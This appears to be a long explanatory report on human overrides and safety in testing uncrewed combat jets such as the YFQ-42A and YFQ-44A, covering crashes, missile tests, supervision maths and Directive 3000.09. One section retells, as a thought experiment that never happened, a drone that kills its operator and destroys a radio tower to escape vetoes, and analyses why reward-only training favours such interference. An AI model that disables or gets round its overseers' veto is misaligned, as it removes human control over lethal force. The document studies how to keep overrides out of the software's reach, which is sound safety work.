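The 43 flights show how much the safety of testing a new jet depends on empty land. One crash in 43 flights is a rate of about 2.3 per cent, but with so few flights the true rate could be anywhere between about one in 840 and one in nine. With the lethal area of 0.001 square kilometres and the desert population density of five people per square kilometre used earlier, a crash rate of one in 43 gives 0.00012 expected casualties per flight. For a one-hour flight, that is over 100 times the limit that the military ranges recommend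 for uncrewed aircraft. The software change should have reduced the risk, but a few dozen flights are too few to measure the reduction.

### The case for crashing in tests

In a statement quoted in Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight*, Helfrich said that the response to the crash "validates our approach to accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk". He said the programme was set up to learn, even by "failing forward".

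The argument is strong but incomplete. A fault in shared software exists in every aircraft of the same type. If this one had stayed hidden until the jets were in service, it could have destroyed several of them, perhaps on the first day of a war or beside a crewed fighter. Instead, it destroyed one prototype in the desert and led to a pause of about six weeks. Finding it through slower, more careful testing would also have had a drawback, because a delay leaves the Air Force with fewer aircraft for longer.

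Helfrich also pointed out that the YFQ-44A had kept flying during the pause. Having two manufacturers helps protect the programme, because an error in one company's autopilot is unlikely to be in the other's. The protection is weaker for any software that both aircraft share.

The reports on the return to flight quoted no critics, but there is good reason to doubt parts of his case. He said "we pushed the envelope, identified a risk, learned from the data". Pushing the envelope normally means flying faster, higher or in tighter turns than before. This aircraft was taking off, which is part of every flight, and weight and balance are among the first things any pilot checks. What engineers learn from a crash justifies its cost only if they could not have learned it from a cheaper test. Without a fuller account of the error, outsiders cannot tell whether running a simulation or weighing the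 aircraft would have revealed it.

Timing is a second difficulty, because the Air Force ordered both types into production in June, within six weeks of the YFQ-42A's return to flight. Accepting risk in tests keeps it out of operations only if the tests continue long enough to find the serious faults before squadrons rely on the aircraft. Engineers can correct a software fault after the jets leave the factory, but a weak wing would be much more expensive to fix once a hundred jets had been built with it.

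### From carrying a missile to firing one

By then the Air Force was preparing to fire a missile from the YFQ-44A. It had begun in February with flights carrying an inert AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, which stayed attached to the jet. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026), testers used the first of these flights to measure how the jet handled with the missile aboard. They then checked the data link between jet and missile and confirmed, in a simulated environment, that the aircraft carried out its operator's commands precisely.

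Handling needs this attention partly because a missile changes the weight and balance that an autopilot relies on. An AIM-120 weighs roughly 160 kg, and the YFQ-44A carries its missiles under the wings. If it releases a missile mounted 2 metres from the centreline, the missile on the opposite wing pulls that wing down with a torque of about 3,100 newton metres. The autopilot has to compensate at once, using the new weight.

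The Air Force announced the first firing on 15 July 2026. Warner noted in the newspaper Stars and Stripes that the Air Force did not reveal the date of the test. A photograph in Air Force Materiel Command's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft* has an identifier beginning with 260710, which suggests 10 July.

The missile flew over the Mojave Desert towards a "digital target", an aircraft that existed only as data. Some reports called the missile live, but *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (Stassis, 2026) cites an Air Force spokesperson who said it was inert. It most likely had a real rocket motor but no explosive warhead. General Ken Wilsbach, the Air Force's chief of staff, told Breaking Defense that the missile was "tracking the target", but he did not explain how it could track a simulated aircraft. It may have received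 the target's simulated position by radio.

An inert missile still endangers people. At a hypothetical 1,000 metres per second, it would cover 60 km in one minute, whereas the runaway jet in the first example took five minutes to cover that distance. A test team therefore needs a containment boundary for the missile as well as the aircraft, and has less time to act if the missile goes off course.

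### Who gave the order to fire

According to Anduril's Mark Shushnar, the jet took off from Edwards, and the company's Lattice software received a "target track", data on where the target was and where it was heading. He said an operator then ordered the jet to engage the target, and it fired. New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch* (2026) places the operator on the ground, which is plausible, though neither the Air Force nor Shushnar gave a location. None of the three named the operator or described the chain of command behind the order.

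In its release, the Air Force stated a general rule that the decision to release a weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator". General Dale White, who oversees the Pentagon's most important weapons programmes, said in the same release that the jet could carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements are compatible because a human decides whether to fire and sets the conditions, while the software does the rest, such as positioning the jet and choosing the moment of release.

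Requiring a human order to launch a missile provides a fail-safe, because the missile stays on the aircraft if the radio link drops before the order arrives. The Air Force also said that the operator has command and control of the aircraft "at all times", but this cannot be literally true while the link is lost.

Shushnar said only that the software took in a track, and the jet's sensors could not have found the target because it did not exist. New Atlas's report that the onboard computer sought out the target and locked on to it therefore probably overstates what the software did. The test provides good evidence that the order reached the jet and that the missile left it safely, but no evidence that the software can tell an enemy aircraft from a friendly one or from an airliner. An operator who relies on the software's picture of the target needs it to make that distinction.

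The YFQ-42A fired its first AIM-120 in November 2026 at the Navy's China Lake range, where the Global Hawk had crashed in 1999. General Atomics announced the shot on 30 November in *GA-ASI and USAF Complete Weapons Shot Using YFQ-42 CCA* (2026). The aircraft released the missile from a bay inside the fuselage. Carrying missiles internally helps to hide the aircraft from radar and keeps their weight near the centreline, so releasing one disturbs the balance between the wings less. But the bay doors have to open into fast-moving air, and the missile has to clear the fuselage.

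Neither General Atomics nor Rogoway identifies the person who authorised this launch or describes the target. Airforce Technology's *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* mentions earlier flights that checked whether the jet carried out its operator's commands precisely. The Air Force's rule covers the whole programme, so a human presumably gave the order, but there is less public evidence of a human order for this launch than for the July firing.

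### Real targets over Turkey and Australia

Turkey and Australia had already fired missiles from similar aircraft in December 2025, according to Trevithick, and both used a physical target. A Turkish Kizilelma launched two Gökdoğan missiles, also made in Turkey, and aimed one at a target drone. Later that month, the Australian air force and Boeing fired an AIM-120 from an MQ-28 Ghost Bat and hit a Phoenix, a jet-powered target drone built in Australia.

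| Aircraft | Missile | Target | Person who ordered the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kizilelma, Turkey | Gökdoğan, two launched | A target drone, for one of the two | Trevithick does not say |
| MQ-28, Australia | AIM-120 | Jet-powered target drone, hit | Trevithick does not say |
| YFQ-44A, United States | AIM-120, inert | Digital | An operator, on the ground according to New Atlas |
| YFQ-42A, United States | AIM-120 from an internal bay | Not disclosed by General Atomics | Not disclosed by General Atomics |

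A hit on a real aircraft is better evidence that the weapon works than a hit on a digital target, because the missile has to find the aircraft with its own radar. The test also covers the drone's sensors if they supplied the target's position. However, it puts two uncrewed aircraft and a missile in the air together and produces falling debris. Starting with a digital target is a reasonable way to test one part of the system at a time, as long as real targets follow.

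None of this makes the Turkish or Australian aircraft safer to supervise. A missile hits its target after a human has decided to fire, so a successful hit doesn't show whether the human could have stopped the launch a second earlier.

### An F-22 pilot gives the orders

In early October 2026, an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A drone while both aircraft were in flight. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) quotes the Air Force as saying that the pilot acted as "an airborne 'quarterback'" and gave the drone high-level tactical orders. According to ExecutiveGov (2026), the drone's software interpreted the orders and carried them out in real time, performing hard manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks.

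In an Air Force practice flight over Nevada on 21 October 2025, an F-22 pilot used a tablet to command an MQ-20 Avenger, an older General Atomics jet. Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025) called that a first for the programme, but an F-22 pilot did not control one of the programme's own prototypes until the 2026 flight.

A safety pilot on the X-62A feels every movement of the aircraft and has no job other than supervising it. The F-22 has only one seat, so its pilot has to supervise the drone while flying the fighter, and can correct the drone only by sending it a new order. A busy pilot might need ten seconds to notice a mistake and respond, and in that time a drone flying at 900 km/h travels 2.5 km.

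Broad orders make mistakes harder to notice. If a drone turns right when the pilot tells it to turn left, something is plainly wrong, but if it turns away when told to intercept an aircraft, it may be lining up for a better approach or may have misjudged where the target is. Testers can make mistakes easier to spot by agreeing beforehand on what the drone should do after each order, though this becomes less practical as the software gets more freedom.

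Controlling the drone from nearby also has advantages, since the radio link is less likely to break and the pilot can see the drone. It is unclear from the published accounts whether a ground operator could have taken over from the F-22 pilot, which would have been a sensible precaution on a first attempt.

Other crewed fighters had flown with the prototypes during the summer of 2026, including an F-35A in formation with a YFQ-44A in July. D'Urso reports that these fighters did not control the drones. A crewed fighter beside a prototype could therefore have been there to command it, as the F-22 was in October, or to fly in formation. Pilots in formation can also observe the drone, as a chase crew would.

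Neither the Air Force's release on the July firing nor General Atomics' announcement of the November one mentions any accompanying aircraft. Neither D'Urso nor ExecutiveGov reports that the F-22 was a guard with orders to shoot the drone down, or that it carried missiles, though missiles alone would not have made it an escort fighter.

### Five hundred aircraft by 2032

The Air Force wants 500 combat-ready CCAs by 2032 and eventually 1,000, according to ExecutiveGov. Rogoway describes the 500 as a minimum that counts only aircraft from the programme's first phase. At the end of November 2026, General Atomics was building production aircraft with its own money while the government's funding plans "mature". The Air Force has not disclosed how many jets it ordered in June.

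Building 500 jets appears possible, but paying for them is less certain. Warner reports that Anduril's Ohio factory could deliver up to 150 a year, so at full capacity it could build 500 in three years and four months. At $28 million each, they would cost about $14 billion. Stassis reports that the Air Force's fiscal 2027 budget request includes $996.5 million for buying CCAs. That would pay for about 36 jets, even if all of it went to aircraft. The request includes another $1.37 billion for development.

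Both types were due to join the Air Force's existing aircraft in the Emerald Flag exercise in December 2026. Nine companies have received early design contracts for the programme's second phase, whose jets could differ considerably in appearance and cost.

A large fleet will need a much lower crash rate than a few prototypes. If 500 jets each made 100 flights a year and crashed once every 1,000 flights, the Air Force would lose 50 jets a year, worth about $1.4 billion. Many of those flights would also be beside crewed fighters or near ordinary air bases, without empty desert to keep people safe if an autopilot gets the jet's weight wrong.

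## When an override can be relied on

Supervisors of these aircraft had anywhere from no time to more than two hours to act, and they used very different methods.

| Case | What failed | Who noticed | Who could act, and by what channel | Time available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hellcat, 1956 | Radio control | Operators | Crewed aircraft, with guns and rockets | Over two hours | Every shot missed; the drone ran out of fuel |
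| Global Hawk, 1999 | Nothing aboard; another range sent a test command | Chase crew, too late | Nobody | None | Loss of a healthy aircraft |
| QF-4E, 2004 | The aircraft stalled | Controller | Controller, by termination command | Not public | Crash on the test range |
| Reaper, 2009 | Satellite link | Crew | Fighter, with a missile; later the crew, by satellite | Perhaps two hours | Deliberate crash on a mountain |
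| Fire Scout, 2010 | Radio link, then the lost-link plan | Operators | Operators, through a second ground station | About 35 more minutes to Washington | Safe return |
| X-47B, 2013 | One of three navigation computers | Onboard software | The software, then the operators by radio | Two minutes to landing | Safe landing ashore |
| Reaper, Kanoya, 2023 | Uplink, then the handover to the pilot | Crew, who misread it | Pilot, with the throttle lever or antenna switch | 15 seconds | Crash on the runway |
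| X-62A dogfights, 2023 | Nothing, according to the testers | – | Safety pilot, with a switch | Seconds | No pilot intervention |
| Okhotnik, 2024 | Control of the drone, cause unknown | Not public | Escort pilot, with a missile | Not public | Wreck fell on enemy-held ground |
| YFQ-42A, 2026 | Weight and balance figures in the autopilot | Not public | Probably nobody | Probably seconds | Crash after take-off |

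Together, these cases suggest that an override can be relied on only if people have time to use it and know when to do so, the original fault cannot disable it, and an enemy cannot use it.

### Enough time to act

Suppose a jet stops obeying commands while flying at 250 m/s (900 km/h) straight towards its containment boundary, 40 km away. It will cross the boundary in 160 seconds. If the operators need 20 seconds to notice, the range safety officer needs 60 to decide, and carrying out the decision takes another 30, that leaves 50 seconds. These times are invented but reasonable.

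If the jet is flying at a height of 10 km, the wreck takes about 45 seconds to fall and, as in the first example, keeps moving towards the boundary as it falls. That leaves about five of those 50 seconds. At 1 km the fall takes only 14 seconds, which leaves 36.

The same figures give the closest point to the boundary at which the override still works:

**distance needed = speed × (time to notice + decide + act + fall) = 250 × 155 ≈ 39 km**

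If the failure happens closer to the boundary than that, the wreck will land outside it even if the termination system works perfectly. The test team can keep the jet farther from the boundary, fly it more slowly, or shorten one of the four times. The decision time is usually the easiest to shorten. If the officer has agreed beforehand which signs justify destroying the jet, and needs only ten seconds to check them, the distance falls by 12.5 km.

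A plan that works with average reaction times can still fail often. If operators usually notice a problem within 20 seconds, the five-second margin is still too small whenever they take longer than 25, which might be one time in four. Planners should therefore use a slow reaction time, measured late in a long and boring flight, instead of a typical one.

The crew at Kanoya had 15 seconds, and the YFQ-42A was probably already too low for anyone to help. Only an automatic safeguard, such as the runtime assurance on the X-62A, is fast enough for failures like these.

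### Safeguards that do not fail together

Suppose a drone has two safeguards, each of which fails once in 100 demands. If their failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 demands. Now add a common cause, such as a flat battery that powers both, which disables the pair once in 500 demands. The chance of losing both becomes:

**1/500 + (499/500) × (1/10,000) ≈ 0.0021, or about once in 476**

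The common cause now accounts for about 95 per cent of the joint failures, so improving either safeguard barely helps:

| Change to the design | Every safeguard fails once in |
|---|---|
| No change | 476 demands |
| Make one safeguard ten times as reliable | 498 demands |
| Add a third safeguard that uses the same battery | 500 demands |
| Make the common cause half as frequent | 909 demands |
| Add an unrelated safeguard that fails one time in five | 2,381 demands |

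An escort fighter could be the unrelated safeguard in the last row. A failure rate of one in five would be unacceptable for a termination system, but the fighter still helps more than any of the other changes because it does not depend on the drone's battery, radio or software. Adding a second fighter of the same type may achieve little, as the two Scorpions showed in 1956.

Human supervisors can also all be wrong for the same reason. If the operator, the test director and the range safety officer all look at data from the drone's own transmitter, one bad sensor can mislead all three, so their agreement is little better evidence than one person's opinion.

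The rate of common-cause failures is also the hardest figure in the calculation to establish. A team would need about 1,500 demands without a joint failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in 500. In practice, engineers have to look for shared parts and assumptions one by one, and they can overlook some.

### Knowing when to destroy the aircraft

Take the simplest decision, in which a commander can either destroy a drone or leave it alone. If nobody acts, it causes harm *H* with probability *p*. Destroying it has a cost *D*, which includes the price of the aircraft and any harm the wreck is likely to do. Destroying it is the better choice when:

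**p × H > D, or p > D / H**

If *D* is $30 million and *H* is equivalent to $600 million, the threshold is 5 per cent. Putting a price on people's lives is uncomfortable, but a commander who refuses to do it still has to decide whether to destroy the drone. Under this rule, the commander should destroy a drone with a 6 per cent chance of causing harm. It would most likely have harmed nobody, so many correct decisions will look like mistakes afterwards.

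The threshold depends on what is below the drone. If the wreck would fall on a town and do $300 million of harm on average, *D* rises to $330 million and the threshold to 55 per cent. The threshold also depends on how likely the attempt is to succeed. If an attempt works half the time and costs the same whether or not it works, the probability of harm must be twice as high to justify it. The rockets fired at the Hellcat over California turned out to have no chance of success, so no estimate of the danger from the drone could have justified firing them.

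The rule does not specify when the commander should act. Control may return, as it did for the Reaper in 2009, so waiting may save the aircraft. It adds no risk as long as a later attempt would be just as safe and just as likely to succeed. The commander should then wait until the last moment that the time calculation allows, unless the drone is about to leave empty land and fly over a town.

The commander also has to allow for false alarms. Suppose one flight in 1,000 produces a real runaway, and an alarm detects 99 per cent of them but goes off on 1 per cent of normal flights. A million flights would then produce 990 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones, so only about 9 per cent of alarms would be correct. If a real runaway causes harm 30 per cent of the time, *p* is 2.7 per cent, which is below the 5 per cent threshold.

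A second, independent warning of equal accuracy, perhaps from a chase pilot, raises the chance of a real runaway to 91 per cent and *p* to 27 per cent. It can therefore be worth waiting for, provided the jet is still far enough from the boundary.

### Keeping an enemy away from the override

An override that lets the operators stop an aircraft may let an enemy stop it too. The Global Hawk crashed because staff at another range sent a genuine command with no hostile intent. An enemy who could send the same command could bring down an aircraft deliberately. If every drone in a fleet accepted the same key, the theft of that key would put the whole fleet at risk.

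If a drone destroys itself whenever it loses its signal, an enemy can destroy it by jamming, without needing a key. This fail-safe suits an empty test range, where hostile jamming is unlikely. Over a battlefield, the drone's owner could lose more aircraft to it than to runaways. An override is worth having only if it prevents more harm than an enemy could do with it, so one that is worth having in a test may not be in a war.

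Another difficulty is deciding who should have the authority to switch off the software. In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on military AI. It bars suppliers from disabling deployed models without approval, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. This makes sense for security, since an employee of the supplier, or an intruder in its network, could otherwise disable the military's software during a battle. But the supplier's engineers may be the first to recognise a dangerous fault, and getting approval takes time. It would help if they had a fast way to warn the officer who has the authority.

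In a letter about the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that foreign adversaries might deliberately trigger incidents by interfering with hastily fielded systems. He also asked how the Pentagon would keep autonomous weapons from attacking American troops. The interference he describes is plausible, but his letter is not evidence that it has happened.

### Whether needing an override counts against autonomy

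One could argue from these precautions that machines cannot be trusted with autonomy. On this argument, trustworthy software would not need a safety pilot with a switch, an officer with a termination command or a fighter with a missile. The test teams know the software better than anyone else, and their insistence on these precautions would mean that they do not trust it and that nobody else should.

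Needing an override may show only that an aircraft's reliability is unproven. Test teams do not yet fully trust the software in uncrewed combat aircraft, but ranges and test teams also take precautions when no software is making tactical decisions. Ranges put termination systems on rockets that follow a fixed flight programme. Test teams fly new crewed aircraft in closed airspace with a chase aircraft alongside, although a highly trained pilot is at the controls. They do so because a failure could kill people and nobody knows how likely it is.

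The cases in the table support this reply. The known causes of failure included lost radio links, a wrong figure in an autopilot and a lever in the wrong position. In 1999 the override itself caused the accident. None of the known causes was software that chose a bad goal. However, hardly any of these aircraft carried software that could make tactical choices, so the cases cannot show that such software is safe.

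The comparison with rockets also has limits. Radar can show that a rocket has left its planned path, but it may not show that an aircraft has chosen the wrong target, because the aircraft may still be inside every boundary. Past rocket flights are also good evidence about the next one, since a rocket flies much the same mission each time. A combat drone will meet situations that its designers did not foresee, some of them created deliberately by an enemy. *Autonomous Drones Will Not Replace Fighter Pilots, They Will Be Their Wingmen* (Moscioni, 2025) quotes Brigadier General Doug Wickert, who commanded the test wing at Edwards, as saying that AI can do "unexpected things" in flight.

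Even a fair win in a dogfight shows only that an AI agent can fight well, so it does not establish that a human can reliably override the agent. In DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, a simulator competition, an AI agent from Heron Systems beat an F-16 instructor in all five fights. Moscioni, a former Navy pilot, points out that the instructor wore a virtual-reality headset and felt none of the forces of a real dogfight, and that both sides flew the same type of aircraft.

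An override can still be worth keeping after the software has proved reliable. Launch operators still fit termination systems to rocket types that have flown hundreds of times. If a drone went out of control only once in 100,000 flights but could then do $600 million of harm, an override that always worked would be worth up to $6,000 per flight. The presence of an override is therefore weak evidence of how much anyone trusts the machine.

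### The story of the drone that attacked its operator

An override is of little use if the software learns to work against it. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, gave the best-known illustration at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023. He described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites, while a human operator had the final say over each strike. In his account, the drone killed the operator because it missed out on points whenever the operator refused a strike. When its trainers penalised it for this, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

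None of this happened, even in a simulation. After the Society published a summary of the talk and news outlets repeated the story, the Air Force denied running any such test. Hamilton told the Society that he had misspoken and had meant a "thought experiment" from outside the military. He still considered the outcome plausible.

The story is therefore not evidence of how any real drone behaves, but its logic is simple. Suppose a drone gets ten points per site and its operator forbids three of every ten strikes. Over ten sites, a drone that obeys scores 70 points and one that removes the veto scores 100. If the training program rewards only points, and the simulation lets the drone interfere with the operator, training will favour interference. Penalising one method of interference leaves others available, as with the communications tower in the story.

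It is safer not to rely on rewards alone to protect the override. If designers also awarded ten points for a strike the operator forbids, the drone would gain nothing by silencing the operator, but it might learn to propose bad strikes because it would get the points either way. The software's goals matter much less if the override runs on separate equipment that the software cannot command, as the X-62A's safety trips do. An armed drone could still attack a radio tower, so the separation has to cover weapons release too.

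### One supervisor for many drones

An escort fighter for each drone is practical for a few prototypes but not for a large fleet. Moscioni reports that the Air Force wants at least 1,000 uncrewed fighters to accompany 300 new crewed fighters and at least 200 F-35s. One escort for each drone would require twice as many crewed fighters as planned. It would also defeat the purpose of the drones, which is to add to what the crewed fighters can do.

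One person can supervise several drones by radio as long as the drones rarely need help at the same time. Suppose each drone needs help for one minute in every 30. When a supervisor with two drones is helping one, there is about a 3 per cent chance that the other also needs help. With ten drones, the chance that at least one of the other nine needs help is 26 per cent.

These figures assume that the drones have problems independently of one another, which is least likely in combat. An enemy jammer or a faulty software update can affect all ten at once. If the supervisor needs 60 seconds for each decision, the last drone flies for nine minutes, covering 135 km, before the supervisor gets to it.

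A single order to the whole group, such as "return to base", saves the supervisor from commanding each drone in turn, but one mistaken or false order then affects every drone. The order should therefore do little damage if it is wrong. A mistaken recall of ten healthy drones wastes the mission, but a mistaken order to destroy them also loses the aircraft.

Each drone needs an automatic safeguard aboard for urgent failures, and the supervisor can deal with whatever the safeguard cannot handle. According to Moscioni, DARPA envisages a similar division for combat, in which a human may choose the strategy and the targets while the software flies the aircraft. Dividing the work this way works for large numbers of drones, but they would probably all carry the same safeguard software, so an error in it would be a common-cause failure across the fleet. Escorting a small sample of drones during tests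 could help find such an error before the rest fly.

### When the test safeguards are gone

A drone's good safety record on a test range may be due in large part to the range's overrides. Suppose its software makes a dangerous error once in 200 flights and the overrides catch 99 per cent of these errors. Testers will see one accident in 20,000 flights. If the same drone is used in combat without those overrides, it will have one accident in 200 flights, 100 times as many. How often a person or an automatic system had to step in during testing is therefore a much better guide to what will happen in combat than the number of accidents.

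Some test safeguards are unavailable in war. The Okhotnik flew without closed airspace or empty ground below it, and in combat a chase aircraft would itself be a target. The military may deliberately remove other safeguards, such as a termination receiver that an enemy could exploit. In a test, the least dangerous state is usually a crash on empty ground, but in combat it may be a flight home with all weapons aboard, which requires navigation that the enemy is trying to jam.

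The Pentagon wants to field such systems quickly. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a new command for drones and robots is due to start operating by 1 October 2027. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, the two officials in charge of setting it up have written that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will decide which systems the military buys in quantity.

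A good argument for testing in combat is that it reveals faults no range can reproduce. But a list of successful missions, like the X-62A's record of no interventions, is little evidence that the override works.

The human's role may also change. In the YFQ-44A's July 2026 test, an operator had to order the missile launch, so a broken link would have kept the missile on the aircraft. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries a Bloomberg report that new US targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, describes future systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The official was describing current practice, so the two accounts can both be true.

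If the human can only veto an attack, a broken link blocks the veto and the attack goes ahead. Designers can prevent this by allowing an attack only while the link works, but then the drone cannot attack when the link is jammed, and being able to do so is a main reason for giving it more autonomy. A veto may also come too late. With the reaction times used for the runaway jet, an operator would need 110 seconds to stop an attack that software could easily carry out in five.

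### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US rules on how much of this to leave to software are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. The directive dates from 2012 and was last updated in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered a new version within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive has never had a fixed revision schedule before. No replacement appears to have been published, so the 2023 text is the best available guide to the rules in force.

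The central rule of US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human to approve every shot. Breaking Defense reported when the 2023 version came out that it does not prohibit any particular weapon system. The directive allows autonomous weapons that select and attack targets without further human input, but they normally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding.

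The directive calls a weapon "semi-autonomous" if it attacks only targets an operator has selected, so an uncrewed fighter can fly the whole mission by itself and still be semi-autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* warns that people routinely confuse the directive's categories. The operator may select a particular group of enemy aircraft and let the software time the shot, but selecting every aircraft of a certain model is too broad. A fighter that can attack only targets an operator has selected does not need the senior review.

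The testing rules apply to both categories. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and look for unanticipated behaviour. After software changes, they must check that the critical safety features still work. Before an autonomous weapon that needs senior review is fielded, they must also show that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

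The directive calls for controls that trained operators can readily understand, accurate feedback on the system's status, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The military must be able to disengage or deactivate a deployed AI system that behaves in unintended ways. If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the time and area its operators intended, it must break off the attack or request further instructions.

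These requirements are sensible but much less specific than the rules for test ranges. The directive sets no maximum time for deactivation and no minimum reliability, and it does not require the off switch to be independent of the software it stops. The crew at Kanoya had a clear procedure but still lost their aircraft. One figure could hardly suit every weapon from a small missile to a ship, and the directive does make a senior official responsible for overseeing minimum standards of risk and reliability. Requiring each programme to state and test its own figures for the override would still be useful.

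The directive is also mainly concerned with weapons that attack something their operators did not intend. It largely relies on general safety standards to cover a runaway drone that crashes into a house without firing anything. It does not cover unarmed aircraft, so it would not have applied to the Hellcat or the Global Hawk.

Using a prototype in combat counts as fielding, so the military cannot avoid the second review by calling a combat mission a trial. But the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need, and the directive sets no time limit on a waiver. A waiver granted at the start of a war would remove these reviews at the same time as the aircraft lost the safeguards of the test range.

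The directive requires the military to keep checking for changes in a weapon or its surroundings that call for new tests. It is uncertain how well programmes will do this. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of ten officials, each from a different military AI project. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. Some of the ten projects were at an early stage, so perhaps nobody had decided yet.
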